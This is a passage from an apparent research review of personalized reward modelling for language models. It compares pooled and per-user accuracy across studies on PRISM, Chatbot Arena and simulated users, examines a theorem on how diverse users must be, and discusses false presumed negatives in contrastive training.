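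VRF's cautious loss seems to matter. On PRISM, VRF was right 61.8% of the time with that loss and 58.2% with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices fell between the two, at 60.1%. LoRe scored 60.0% in the same experiment, so its personal weights gave no gain over the pooled model.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria before it scores an answer. It can also add scores based on similar users. On PRISM, 16 scores from the user's own history gave an accuracy of 66.7%, and adding scores from eight similar users raised this to 68.1%. Using only the eight similar users gave 57.7%, so their preferences were a poor replacement for the user's own. Adding sixteen similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 64.6%, presumably because the extra users were less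 similar.

The table gives accuracy for a model trained on pooled choices and for one with personal terms. For RBD, both columns use the same trained model, with and without its deviations.

| Study and data | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, ratings of Reddit summaries | 60.9% | 62.9% |
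| Lee and colleagues, similar artificial users | 94.7% | 96.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, very diverse artificial users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 72.7% |

The studies differed in both data and training. Zhang and colleagues' two datasets had been filtered to keep the people whose choices looked easiest to personalize. Lee and colleagues compared each person's highest- and lowest-rated answers to a prompt, which leaves out many close calls. They also retrained their whole network, while RBD was limited to fixed embeddings.

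The tests also differ. Eldagla and colleagues removed only the personal part. VRF and P-GenRM differ from their pooled competitors in other ways too, such as a different loss or written reasoning, which could explain part of the gain. A version of VRF that gave everyone the same weights would help separate the effect of personalization from that of the other differences, but Lee and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

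These results are compatible with a real but small personal signal in ordinary preference data. The gains on unfiltered human choices are about two points, which a simpler method could easily miss. For Lee and colleagues' artificial users, the benefit also grows with diversity, from 1.9 points for similar users to 4.9 for very diverse ones.

Their results for another method, PReF, show that moving too far from the population can make predictions less accurate for new users. Among very diverse artificial users, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for those in its training data, but 81.1% of the time for new users with nine comparisons each. The pooled model was right about 90% of the time for both groups.

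The earlier results from *Personalized RewardBench* showed that personal information helps much more when the test consists of cases where people's needs differ. On that benchmark, Ma and colleagues also found that larger general-purpose models didn't reliably do better. One model with 20 billion parameters scored below a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

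### How diverse do users have to be?

Kang (2026) analyses the question mathematically in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. As in LoRe, each person has weights on hidden features that everyone shares, and the system has to learn both the weights and the features. If everybody valued humour and brevity in the same proportion, their choices would show only the combined effect of the two, so a new user who liked humour but not brevity would be hard to serve.

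Kang's condition is that people's weights vary enough to expose any error in the features that would change someone's best answer. Kang proves that when this condition holds, the total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. When it fails, the loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods.

However, the proofs also assume that each person's best answer scores higher than the second-best by at least a fixed margin. Two models that give nearly identical scores must then recommend the same answers. Together with Kang's other assumptions, this seems to make the diversity condition hold automatically, even for people with identical tastes. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to check whether a real group of users is diverse enough. Kang's experiments don't show how to check this either,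 because they use simulated users who satisfy the assumptions.

The kind of diversity that makes preferences easier to learn is different from the kind that makes personalization worthwhile. Personalization is worthwhile only when people's tastes differ, because a pooled model can serve people with the same tastes perfectly well.

### What shared taste means for presumed negatives

The more taste a user shares with other people, the more of the presumed negatives are false. In the example of short and long answers, 70% of other people's picks are long. So 70% of the presumed negatives match the taste of a user who prefers long answers, but only 30% match the taste of a user who prefers short ones.

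Most people are in the first position if Eldagla and colleagues' results apply to them. When a stranger's reward model predicts your choices as well as your own does, you would choose most of the answers that strangers choose. Training against those answers removes the information that produced nearly all of RBD's improvement and most of the improvement in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. But these studies compared answers from language models, and people may differ more in how they write than in which answers they prefer.

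The contrast is more useful when the user's tastes are the opposite of other people's. If the user prefers short answers by four to one and other people prefer long ones by four to one, the density ratio gets the user's order right but exaggerates the preference to 16 to one. Starting from other people's preferences would put the user's chance of choosing a short answer at 20%, an estimate that would be misleading until the user had made about ten choices.

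Random strangers can be poor negatives even when the population is diverse. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, their picks cancel out, and the contrast just reproduces the user's own ranking. The developer needs people who consistently disagree with the user about the choice in question. A model with negative weights, such as RBD, could in principle find them, but it would first need enough of the user's own choices to determine what they disagree about.
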